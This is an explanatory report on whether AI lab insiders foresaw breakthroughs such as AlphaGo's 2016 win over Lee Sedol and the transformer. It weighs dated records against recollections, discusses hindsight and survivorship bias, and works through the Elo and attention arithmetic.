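# How well insiders at AI labs foresaw deep-learning breakthroughs, from AlphaGo to ChatGPT

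## What counts as foreseeing a breakthrough, and what evidence can show it?

People who work at artificial intelligence (AI) labs see what a new system can do before the public does, sometimes by many months, so governments, investors and journalists often give weight to their predictions. One way to judge whether the predictions deserve that weight is to look at past breakthroughs. Between 2016 and 2022, a series of results changed what many people thought AI could do, and this report asks what those closest to the work had expected before each one.

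Most of the evidence comes from five cases. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London lab DeepMind to play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one (Google DeepMind). In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. In May 2020 *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a model from the San Francisco lab OpenAI that could pick up a new task from a few typed examples. In March 2022 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also from OpenAI, reported that people preferred the answers of a small model tuned on human judgements to those of an untuned GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.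 On 30 November 2022 OpenAI put the chatbot ChatGPT online as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022).

### Networks, compute and language models

All five cases concern neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that turns one set of numbers into another, such as a position on a Go board into a promising move, or a stretch of text into a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. To train a network, a computer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. "Deep learning" means training networks that have many layers.

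Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Vaswani and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train the larger of their translation models, which took three and a half days on eight chips. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, some four million times as many, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Compute matters to the study of foresight mainly because a lab has to pay for it before it knows the result.

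A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses a vast collection of text and no particular task. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Ouyang and colleagues point out that continuing a text is a different goal from carrying out a user's request. They addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank several answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is trained further to produce answers that the second model predicts would rank high.

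### Who is an insider?

Here, an insider is someone who saw a system's results before the public did and who worked on the system, or worked at or directed the lab that built it. A professor who reads every paper is an outsider by this definition, and so is an employee of the lab who learns about the system from the news. Willison (2023) reproduces a press account saying that many OpenAI staff outside the ChatGPT project, some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched. Others had a long head start, because OpenAI made ChatGPT from a series of models that finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the release.

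A sentence like "OpenAI expected this" can therefore be misleading, because people within the lab may have disagreed considerably. Researchers on a project know its failures and half-working versions in detail. Lab leaders know less of that detail, but they compare several projects and decide which to fund. Staff elsewhere in the lab may have seen a demonstration and heard gossip about the project, and they have less personal stake in the result.

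Some evidence from a distant field suggests that these positions affect accuracy. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do, then checked the forecasts against data from 13,248 audience members. People who create acts were better than managers at judging other people's novel acts, but had no such advantage with their own. INSEAD Knowledge's account of the study adds that creators overrate their own work, especially if they have had past successes. If the pattern carried over to AI, the best person to ask about a new model would be a researcher on a neighboring project. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, because an audience judges a circus act in one evening, while the consequences of a new kind of neural network can take years to appear.

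Closeness to a subject may even make people worse at foreseeing change. A speaker in a forecasting class published by Edge (2015) repeated a remark by John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, that the analysts quickest to see that East Germany was collapsing were new to the case and the veterans were the slowest. The anecdote is second-hand, but it suggests that people who settle early on an explanation find it hard to drop, which one could look for in a lab.

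### Five things to be right about

Foreseeing a breakthrough can mean predicting several things. Feasibility is whether a method will work at all, and timing is when it will work. Size is how strong the result will be, for instance whether a program will beat a good amateur or the world's best player. Significance is how widely the result will matter beyond the task itself, and reception is how the public will respond.

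Suppose a researcher named Ana is building a program to read fire-damaged manuscripts. She writes to a colleague that within a year it will read a burnt page better than any living scholar, and that perhaps fifty historians will want to use it. Eleven months later the program can read that well. A month after its release, two million people have used it, most of them to read their grandparents' letters. Ana was right about what the program would be able to do and when, but she underestimated the number of users by a factor of forty thousand. If an interviewer asks her years later whether she saw it coming, she can honestly answer yes or no, depending on whether she takes the question to be about the program's ability or its popularity.

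Insiders are probably not equally good at all five. Early access gives them direct evidence on feasibility, and often on size, because a small version that already works is a clue to what a larger one will do. It gives them much less evidence on reception, because the public hasn't used the system yet. Some forecasts, such as "This could be big", are too vague to test on any of the five. Ana's forecast of fifty historians was specific enough to test, and it turned out to be wrong.

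### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence of what someone expected is a dated record, such as a paper, email, poll or statement, from before the outcome was known. Scientific papers can mislead because they may predate later developments but are published after their own results are known. Brown and colleagues present GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis that a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt might grow strongly with its size, but they already had the results when they published. Their paper is therefore better evidence of what they thought would follow from GPT-3 than of how confident they had been before they trained it.

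The next kind of evidence is a bet, meaning money, compute or reputation that people committed before they knew the outcome. A large computing bill is harder to fake than an optimistic email, but on its own it doesn't show how likely people thought success was. If a project costs $10 million and would be worth $200 million if it succeeded, backing it makes sense at any probability of success above 5%, so a funder might have thought the chance was 10% or 90%. Bets of reputation are also ambiguous. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* recounts that AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in public with US$1 million in prize money at stake. That suggests confidence, but an honourable defeat by the best player of the decade might also have been decent publicity.

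Recollections, the accounts people give once they know the outcome, come last. In a typical example, *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's leader Demis Hassabis (2026) looks back after ten years and describes later successes as further proof of "what I knew the moment we won the match in Seoul", that the technology was ready to speed up science. By the time he wrote this, DeepMind had largely solved protein structure prediction, and he had shared a Nobel Prize for it. His memory may be accurate, but nobody can tell from the memory alone, and there is experimental evidence on the direction in which such memories tend to err.

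### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias can make people remember having found an outcome more likely than they did at the time. *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, treats this as one of three forms of the bias. The other two concern how likely people now think the event was and how good they believe they are at forecasting.

The classic test of the memory form used President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to put a probability on fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme. The students were not told that their memory would be tested. Some time after the trips, they received the same list in a different order and were asked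 to give the same probabilities again. If they had forgotten one, they were to give the probability they would have given on the eve of the visit. After that, they marked which events they believed had happened.

Fischhoff and Beyth counted a student as showing the bias if more of the student's answers had moved toward the outcome than away from it, so random forgetting would put about half the students in that group. For events the students believed had happened, about three quarters showed the bias. The share was 67% among those who recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% among those who did so after three to six months, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For events the students believed had not happened, only 57% showed the bias, which chance could easily produce.

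Misremembering their forecasts made the past look more predictable to the students than it had been. By their own account, one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance took place. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, hardly any had. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that someone who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% will resolve to be ready for the next 50% event, and be caught out again by the next 30% event. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research (2025)* also warns that seeing no surprises in the past leaves people open to many in the future.

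Some students had made no forecast before the trips and only reconstructed afterwards what they would have said. Their answers were biased in the same direction, and Fischhoff and Beyth found little sign that stating a prediction explicitly protects the memory of it. So unless someone recorded the forecast at the time, the memory of a researcher who made a numerical forecast about GPT-3 in 2019 is not much more reliable than that of a colleague who never made one.

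The memory effect has replicated better than some related findings. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found it again with the classic design in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, recalled expectations also shifted towards the outcome, even though participants rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. A separate 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, on how people judge historical episodes when they know the ending, has replicated less well. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications, two of which failed.

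The students had nothing at stake in their answers, while the founder of an AI lab has a reputation for vision to maintain, so the pull toward remembering that one knew is probably, if anything, stronger for the founder. A recollection of having been surprised goes against that pull and so deserves somewhat more trust than a recollection of having known, though an accidental hit is also an appealing story to tell.

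### Survivorship and incentives

Even if insiders remembered their early beliefs perfectly, survivorship bias would remain a problem. Suppose a hundred teams each believe firmly in their own idea, and five of the ideas work. If journalists interview only those five teams, early belief will look infallible, although it was right only one time in twenty. A list of famous AI successes has the same defect because it leaves out the teams whose ideas failed.

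Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly forecasting a very rare success can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the available evidence seldom predict them. Forecasters who overreact to a promising signal predict them often and are occasionally right, so they are over-represented among people who correctly predicted an extreme success. Denrell and Fang derive this from a formal model and find it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that Fang extends the warning to people who foresaw a disruptive technology. Such people also tend to be promoted and grow rich, so the leaders whose opinions get the widest hearing may owe their position partly to one successful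 bet.

The argument applies less neatly to someone with private information. If a forecaster had seen results that nobody else had, the evidence may have supported an extreme forecast. To tell whether a correct forecast came from good information or a tendency to make bold predictions, one needs the same person's other forecasts, including those that failed. The private emails of OpenAI's leaders from 2016 to 2018 are so useful because they contain failed predictions as well as correct ones.

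Financial incentives also distort the record of what insiders believed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and says developers also need specialised labour. A founder who tells investors and recruits that success is doubtful and ten years away will struggle to raise money or hire, so public optimism is weak evidence of private belief. Insiders also have reasons to understate their expectations. A lab may not want to alert its competitors, and researchers who write for scientific reviewers learn to keep their claims modest. A prediction made well before a breakthrough may therefore still be insincere. A private message to a colleague who could check the claim is generally better evidence than a press release from the same week, although people also raise funds and recruit in private messages.

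## Did DeepMind expect AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol is probably the easiest of the five cases to score, because it had a fixed date, five games and a winner. DeepMind's team seems to have expected to win, though with less certainty than its own test results, taken at face value, would suggest. It badly misjudged how many people would care about the match.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

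In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are very roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, compared with about 10¹²³ for chess. No computer can search all the possible games of either, but chess programs could stop early and use a formula to judge who was ahead. Nobody had found a formula that worked well for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo addressed this problem with two kinds of neural network and a search.

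The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The team first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, until its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44%. The network then trained through self-play, playing against older copies of itself. After each game, training made the winning side's moves slightly more likely and the losing side's slightly less likely. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

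The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner. The team therefore generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a separate game, and trained the network on those.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which means exploring many possible continuations and keeping count of how they turn out. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest score on this formula:

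Q + 5 × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of those simulations, and T is the total number of simulations across all moves from that position.

Suppose T is 100. A natural-looking move has a P of 0.4, and after 80 tries its average result is 0.1, so it scores 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. An odd-looking move has a P of 0.05, but after four tries its average result is 0.2, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The next simulation follows the odd move. If its results stay good, it will keep getting simulations even though a human would rarely play it.

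When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo took the value network's estimate of it and also played the game out quickly to the end, using a cruder set of move probabilities. It averaged the two results and updated Q for every move along the path. When its thinking time was up, it played the move that the simulations had tried most often.

Even specialists were surprised that AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger one trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues write that this was presumably because humans choose from a more diverse set of promising moves. Intuition was therefore a poor guide to which parts would help, and the team had to test them.

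### From a bet to a public challenge

David Silver, who had written a doctoral thesis on computer Go, and his colleague Aja Huang began the project in 2013, according to Hurley, in *Where does AlphaGo go now*. They first asked whether a network could pick good moves from the board position alone, without search. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that it could to some extent. Their network chose the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a 6-dan player, a strong amateur. Without search, it beat GnuGo, a traditional program, in 97% of games and matched a search program that simulated two million positions per move.

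The 2014 paper, from fifteen months before the Lee match, shows that the team had early evidence that the approach could work. But GnuGo was a weak opponent. Silver and colleagues later reported that networks of this kind won only 11% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which was itself only a 2-dan amateur. A reader of the 2014 paper could reasonably have concluded that networks would improve Go programs a lot without expecting one to beat the best player of the decade soon.

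Silver's own confidence seems to have come from an episode the paper doesn't mention. In *David Silver*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded about four years after the match, he recalls a bet within the team on whether a network without search could beat a dan-level human player. A player of that strength had joined the team, so they tried it, and the network won. Silver found the network's strength "profoundly surprising", and says he felt from then on that reaching world champion level was inevitable. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview with Communications of the ACM, he similarly describes reaching amateur dan strength without search as the point when it was "time to hit the accelerate button".

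The word "inevitability" comes from a recollection, made after the match had proved it right. The bet is better evidence of what insiders expected, because people only bet when they disagree. At least some of the people closest to the work must have doubted that the network could do it. When asked which side he had been on, Silver said that he tends to be an optimist.

DeepMind did then expand the project, but the commitment was modest by later standards, and a company could make it even for an idea it thought would probably fail. Silver told Hurley that the core team peaked at about 12 people. The three main training runs in the 2016 paper each used 50 graphics chips and took three weeks, one day and one week.

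DeepMind next tested AlphaGo in London in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (9-dan is the highest rank). The match was private, so a defeat would have done little harm. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games they also played. AlphaGo had therefore lost two games out of ten to a player far below Lee's level, and the paper reported those losses near its end.

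Silver recalls on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the team estimated from its rate of progress when AlphaGo would surpass the best human player, and scheduled the match accordingly. If so, the date was itself a forecast. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the match on 27 January, six weeks before the first game. They wrote that it "should prove to be a fascinating contest" but did not predict who would win. The public challenge was much riskier than the closed match in London, because DeepMind could no longer hide a heavy defeat.

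### What outsiders expected

Rémi Coulom was perhaps the best-qualified outsider. He was a French programmer who had developed the tree search that AlphaGo built on and written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs. In 2014 he told *Wired* that it might take ten years for a computer to win without a handicap, though he added that he didn't like making predictions. Silver and colleagues cite the *Wired* article to support their statement that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Coulom had as much experience with Go programs as anyone at DeepMind, but he probably had less evidence about what deep networks would add to them, since the 2014 network paper came out later that year.

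Go players expected even less of AlphaGo. Ke Jie, a young top Chinese professional, said in a Google DeepMind press release before the match that he used to think a computer wouldn't beat a top player within ten years, if ever. The Fan Hui games changed his mind, but he still expected Lee to win. Lee predicted he would win 5–0, or at worst 4–1, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match*. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the technology beat him within a couple of years, which was much closer than the predictions of people who thought it would take decades.

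Lee then received some inside information the day before the first game, when he listened to Demis Hassabis explain the algorithm. He told reporters that AlphaGo might be able to imitate human intuition a little and that he should be a little nervous (The Korea Times, 2016). He was no longer sure of a clean sweep, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* quotes him as still confident of winning. Hearing how the algorithm worked made his forecast slightly more accurate, and seeing DeepMind's test results might have improved it further.

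In February 2016 Hassabis told a scientific meeting that most Go players gave AlphaGo "a less than 5 percent chance of winning", as GeekWire reported. This is a second-hand account of the players' views, and as the challenger Hassabis had some reason to play up their doubts. University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that the professional Go community gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game, which is different from its chance of winning the match. A program with a 10% chance in each game has less than a 1% chance of winning at least three of five, while a 5% chance of winning the match requires about a 19% chance in each game.

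Some outsiders were less sceptical. GeekWire also reported that a just-for-fun forecast on Good Judgment, a site that pools predictions from volunteers, gave AlphaGo slightly better than even odds. The betting site BitBet favoured Lee at the time. The Good Judgment forecasters were much more accurate than the Go professionals, although they almost certainly didn't know more about Go. They may have given more weight to how fast programs improve, but people who simply didn't know who would win would also give a forecast close to 50%.

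### What the team had seen

People at DeepMind had information about how AlphaGo changed between its October win over Fan Hui and the match in Seoul. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues on a later version, lists the main changes. The team trained the value network on games played by the full program, including its search, rather than by the policy network alone, and repeated the process several times. It also made both networks larger, trained them for longer, and ran them on faster chips.

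AlphaGo improved a lot between October and the Seoul match. The Seoul version won more than half its games against the October version while giving it a handicap of three to four stones, which the weaker side places on the board before play begins. One stone is roughly the difference between neighboring amateur ranks. The October version had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 on even terms, and few humans could give him three or four stones and hope to win. DeepMind made the comparison between versions public only after the Lee Sedol match, so it doesn't count as a dated forecast, but it shows what sort of evidence the team had.

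The clearest dated statement from inside DeepMind is the second half of Hassabis's remark about the 5%. About three and a half weeks before the first game, he said that the Go players didn't realise "how much our system has improved", and that it was still improving. He was speaking publicly with a match to promote, and he gave no probability. But he was right about the improvement, and it was exactly what the outsiders were missing.

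Chris Maddison, who helped build the program and travelled to Seoul, described the team's expectations to the University of Toronto shortly after the match. He said that "no one expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did" after October, but also that internal tests had given the team confidence in its chances.

There are two ways to reconcile these. Maddison was explaining the shock at the press conference after the first game, so by "no one" he may have meant the press and the Go world, in which case there is no conflict. If he also meant the team, the natural reading is that in October nobody at DeepMind expected so much progress by March, but that by March the team had seen it in tests. They could then have been surprised by how fast AlphaGo had improved and still been confident about how it would do against Lee.

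The second reading makes Silver's account of setting the date by extrapolating the team's progress somewhat harder to accept. They may have extrapolated to a program slightly better than Lee and ended up with one that looked far better. But it would be wrong to credit them with foreseeing in October how much the program would improve.

Maddison also said the team didn't know how strong the new version was against a human of Lee's calibre. The October match was still their only firm comparison with a human. Since then they had measured the program's strength only through games between programs, and he pointed out that it is hard to know whether such measurements are accurate until the program plays a person.

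The team had reason to doubt AlphaGo because it sometimes developed what they called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that made it misjudge a position for tens of moves. Silver says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this happened in about one game in five, and that AlphaGo played much worse when it did but otherwise seemed to play far better than any human. Just before the match, everyone on the team held out a hand to show how many games they thought AlphaGo would win. Silver remembers "an amazing spread" in the answers. He guessed four, which he says he based purely on the rate of delusions.

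Silver is recalling a forecast that turned out exactly right, and hindsight bias and the appeal of a good story can both distort such memories. His account is more credible because he gives a reason for the forecast that doesn't depend on the outcome, and because he says his colleagues disagreed, which makes the story less flattering to the team as a whole. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers later used a collection of 100 such positions to check whether a successor program had the same problem, so the delusions were certainly real, but his account is the only evidence for the one-in-five rate before the match.

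### How much a rating lead is worth

A standard way to compare players is the Elo rating, which converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's chance in a single game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a rating gap of zero, each player has a 50% chance of winning, and with a gap of 230 points, the stronger player's chance is 79%. For a gap of 1,000 points, 10^(−2.5) is about 0.0032, so the stronger player's chance is 1/1.0032, or about 99.7%, which means losing roughly one game in 300.

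DeepMind's tests suggested a lead of roughly that size. The 2016 paper rates the October version at 3,140 and Fan Hui at 2,908. The team later plotted the Seoul version on a scale that ran up to 4,500, but cautioned that the ratings came from self-play. A 2017 forum post, *New version of AlphaGo trained only by playing itself beats existing AlphaGo*, puts Lee's rating at around 3,500. The source is weak, but the figure is plausible, since *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaGo's successors, places the best human rating somewhat below 3,700.

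If the Seoul version had been 1,000 points above Lee, AlphaGo would almost certainly have won 5–0. The table shows how the chance of winning each game affects the match result, assuming the games are independent.

| Chance per game | Where the figure comes from | Chance of winning the match | Chance of exactly 4–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Upper end of the Go professionals' estimate | 0.9% | 0.05% |
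| 50% | Two equal players | 50% | 16% |
| 80% | Silver's rate of delusions, if each one costs a game | 94% | 41% |
| 99.7% | A lead of 1,000 Elo points | Almost 100% | 1.6% |

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. A 4–1 score is more than 25 times as likely with an 80% chance of winning each game as with a 99.7% chance, so the one loss is fairly strong evidence against the higher figure. But the score doesn't narrow down AlphaGo's true chance much. A player with a 60% chance of winning each game would score exactly 4–1 about a quarter of the time, and one with a 95% chance would do so about a fifth of the time.

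In the 2017 paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues include the games against Fan Hui and Lee when calculating AlphaGo's ratings, which are otherwise "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". With those games included, the Seoul version's rating is 3,739, about 600 points above the October version's 3,144. At the earlier paper's conversion rate of roughly 230 points per amateur rank, a handicap of three to four stones would have suggested a gain of 700 to 900 points.

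The bias likely arises because versions of the same program share weaknesses. A version that misjudges a certain kind of position will rarely steer an opponent into it on purpose, and an opponent with the same flaw won't exploit the mistake. Lee didn't share these flaws, and Silver remembers him probing for weaknesses throughout the match.

AlphaGo's rating of 3,739 is about 240 points above Lee's 3,500, which gives it an 80% chance of winning each game. This agrees with both the result and Silver's forecast, but the agreement with the result is partly circular, because the match helped to set the rating. The October version, rated 3,144, was about 350 points below Lee and would have had about an 11% chance in each game. The Go professionals had said 5 to 10%, so they had judged the program they had seen quite well. Their mistake was to assume that much the same program would play in March.

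So the insiders' advantage came mostly from newer data, and they seem to have needed no special insight into Go or the future of AI. The last two games showed the limits of that advantage. In the fourth, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had given about a one-in-ten-thousand chance, and the program then played badly. Hurley reports that Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing and the team searched for a bug but found none. Although the team knew roughly how often delusions happened, it didn't know how to explain one. In the fifth game, Silver recalls, the team was convinced that AlphaGo was deluded again, and realised only in the last few moves that its prediction of a win had been correct.

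### The size of the audience

The team predicted the public reaction much less accurately. Silver says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had imagined "maybe some people might care". When he arrived in Seoul and found crowds of journalists and an online audience of 100 million, he realised he had underestimated the event's significance "by several orders of magnitude".

Silver was probably speaking loosely. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so even three of them would mean he had expected an audience of only about 100,000. It is still believable that he underestimated the audience, since he is admitting to a mistake that nobody would have held against him. He had also spent more than a decade on computer Go, which few people outside the field had followed.

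His superiors seem to have expected more attention than he did. In February, Hassabis called the match "our Deep Blue moment", referring to the IBM program whose 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov became world news. DeepMind also scheduled a press conference after every game. Even so, Google wrote after the match that the attention had "exceeded even our wildest imaginations". The phrase sounds like publicity, but Google was still admitting that the lab had underestimated the interest. Hassabis now puts the audience at over 200 million.

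Statements from the time about what the win would mean for AI are more cautious than later ones. In January 2016 Silver and Hassabis expressed a "hope" that their methods could "one day" help with problems such as climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Maddison said after the match that the field was still at the earliest stages of such work. Both statements were right about the general direction, but neither is as certain as Hassabis's current recollection of the moment of victory. In February 2016 Hassabis also thought that AI was decades away from matching human general intelligence, while ten years later he writes that this goal is "on the horizon".

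## Did the transformer's authors know how important it was?

Nothing the eight Google researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" published in 2017 comes close to predicting that almost every leading language model would use their design. They claimed that the transformer translated better than earlier systems and needed much less computing power, and they said they planned to try it on images, audio and video. They were right about translation, and the design later worked on those other kinds of data too. The AlphaGo team found out within a week whether it had judged its program correctly, but the transformer's importance took years to become clear because it depended mostly on other people's work.

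### From reading in order to comparing words

In 2017 most translation systems used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary, a list of numbers that they update after each word. The most popular kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), preserves information from earlier words better than a plain recurrent network. Each update depends on the previous one, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once sits mostly idle. The summary also has to carry information across all the words between two related ones. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), Google's blog post about the paper, gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word from "bank" to "river" before it can determine which kind of bank this is.

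Attention lets a network compare distant words directly. Researchers had been using it for several years, mostly as an addition to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues threw out the recurrent part and kept the attention. For each word, a self-attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query (roughly, what kind of word would be relevant to this one), a key (what kind of word this is) and a value (the information it passes on). With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

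Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ scores every pair of words by multiplying one word's query and the other's key number by number and adding up the products. d is the length of a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Take the phrase "steep river bank" and keys of length 4. Suppose "bank" has the query (2, 0, 1, 0), and the keys are (0, 1, 0, 1) for "steep", (2, 0, 0, 1) for "river" and (0, 1, 2, 0) for "bank". The scores are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 2 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 9%, 67% and 24%. Now suppose each value has two numbers, one for water and one for money: (0, 0) for "steep", (1, 0) for "river" and (0.5, 0.5) for "bank". The weighted average is about 0.79 for water and 0.12 for money. "Bank" started out evenly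 split between the two meanings and is now mostly about water. (In a real network the numbers have no such tidy meanings, and the keys in the 2017 paper had 64 numbers each.)

The layer does the same sum for "steep" and "river", and none of the three sums depends on the others, so the design suits parallel hardware. A transformer still produces its output one word at a time, but during training it already has the correct translation and can process every position at once.

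Self-attention compares every pair of words, so the arithmetic it needs grows quickly with the length of the text. "Attention Is All You Need" estimates that the arithmetic per layer grows with n² × m for self-attention and n × m² for a recurrent layer, where n is the number of words and m is the length of the list that represents each word (512 in the smaller model). Self-attention therefore needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as much for a 5,000-word document. The design suited sentence translation very well, but in 2017 it was less obvious that it would also be the right one for long texts.

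### What the authors claimed in 2017

Translation researchers compare systems by their BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 26.36 with more than three times the compute. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training, with about a twenty-third of the earlier system's compute.

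"Attention Is All You Need" reports an English-to-French translation score of 41.8 in one version and 41.0 in the conference version. Only the higher figure beats the best earlier combination of models, which scored 41.29. A different abstract on the conference's website gives a lower English-to-German score, 27.5, and probably comes from an earlier draft. If so, Vaswani and colleagues were still finding out how strong their model was while they were writing the paper.

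A gain of two BLEU points was a big step in translation, but nobody would have inferred a new era of AI from it. The low training cost was a better clue, because it meant someone could afford to train a much larger model. The authors compared models of different sizes. Going from 28 million to 213 million parameters raised the score on a development test from 24.5 to 26.4, though the largest model also trained for longer. Their only comment on size was that, "as expected, bigger models are better".

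"Attention Is All You Need" reported one result outside translation. On parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, a transformer with little adjustment did "surprisingly well", beating all but two of the earlier systems listed. In the conclusion, the researchers said they were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to extend the transformer to inputs and outputs other than text. They also wanted to restrict attention to nearby positions so that the transformer could handle large inputs such as images, audio and video.

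Uszkoreit went a little further in his blog post of 31 August 2017. He described the transformer as "particularly well suited for language understanding", which covers more than translation, and said that work on images and video had already begun.

The authors clearly expected the design to be useful beyond translation, and they named the right directions. But they left out the use that mattered most over the next few years, which still involved text. Neither the paper nor the post contains a plan to pretrain a transformer on a huge collection of ordinary writing and then use it for many tasks.

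*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017), from the same month, makes their expectations look more complicated. It describes a single network trained on eight tasks, including speech recognition, image classification and translation. Seven of the eight transformer authors worked on it, so they already had the ambition to build one general model. But instead of using a transformer, they combined attention with convolutions, which look for patterns among neighbouring inputs, and with a layer that sends each input to a few of many small specialist networks. They concluded that different tasks needed different components. Removing attention cut English–French translation accuracy from 76% to 72% but left image classification accuracy at 67%.

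Their general model scored 21.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, seven points below the transformer. In June 2017, the same researchers were arguing in one paper that attention was all you need for translation and in another that a general system needed several other components as well. The second paper is probably the best evidence from the time that they did not yet see the transformer as the universal design.

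Google released the transformer's code almost immediately. Kaiser (2017) announced the release on 19 June in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*. MyBroadband's *Google Tensor2Tensor to speed up deep learning research* (2017) lists the transformer as one of several models in the library, alongside the general model and a convolutional translation system. Google's researchers routinely published and shared code, so the release is weak evidence of how valuable anyone there expected the model to be. Nine months later, seven of the transformer's authors still presented it mainly as a translation model in Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues (2018), *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation*, though a paper on that subject would naturally do so.

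### What the authors remember

The authors' later accounts differ quite a lot. Aidan Gomez gave the most confident one, at a 2024 panel that included seven of the eight authors. According to NVIDIA, which hosted the panel, Gomez said the ambition to process every kind of data had been there "on day zero". But Gomez was an intern, and he may not have been on the team yet. A note in the 2017 paper credits Uszkoreit with proposing the idea, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first models, and Gomez with work on the code that replaced the team's earlier version. However, the first design document reportedly had "various tasks" in its title, which would support his account.

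Uszkoreit has the best claim to have believed early that the transformer could work. He had co-written a 2016 paper that used attention without a recurrent network, which Vaswani and colleagues cite as one of the few exceptions to the usual practice of combining the two. Uszkoreit says that even his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical about abandoning recurrent networks. Mat Kelcey, a Google colleague who heard about the project from team member Llion Jones, doubted that it would work, and now calls this the biggest wrong prediction of his life. Working at the same company and talking to the team clearly wasn't enough to foresee the project's success.

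Jones remembers being surprised too. He told the panel that the team had begun removing parts of the model, expecting its performance to drop, but it improved instead. If that is right, the team came to the claim in the paper's title late in the project.

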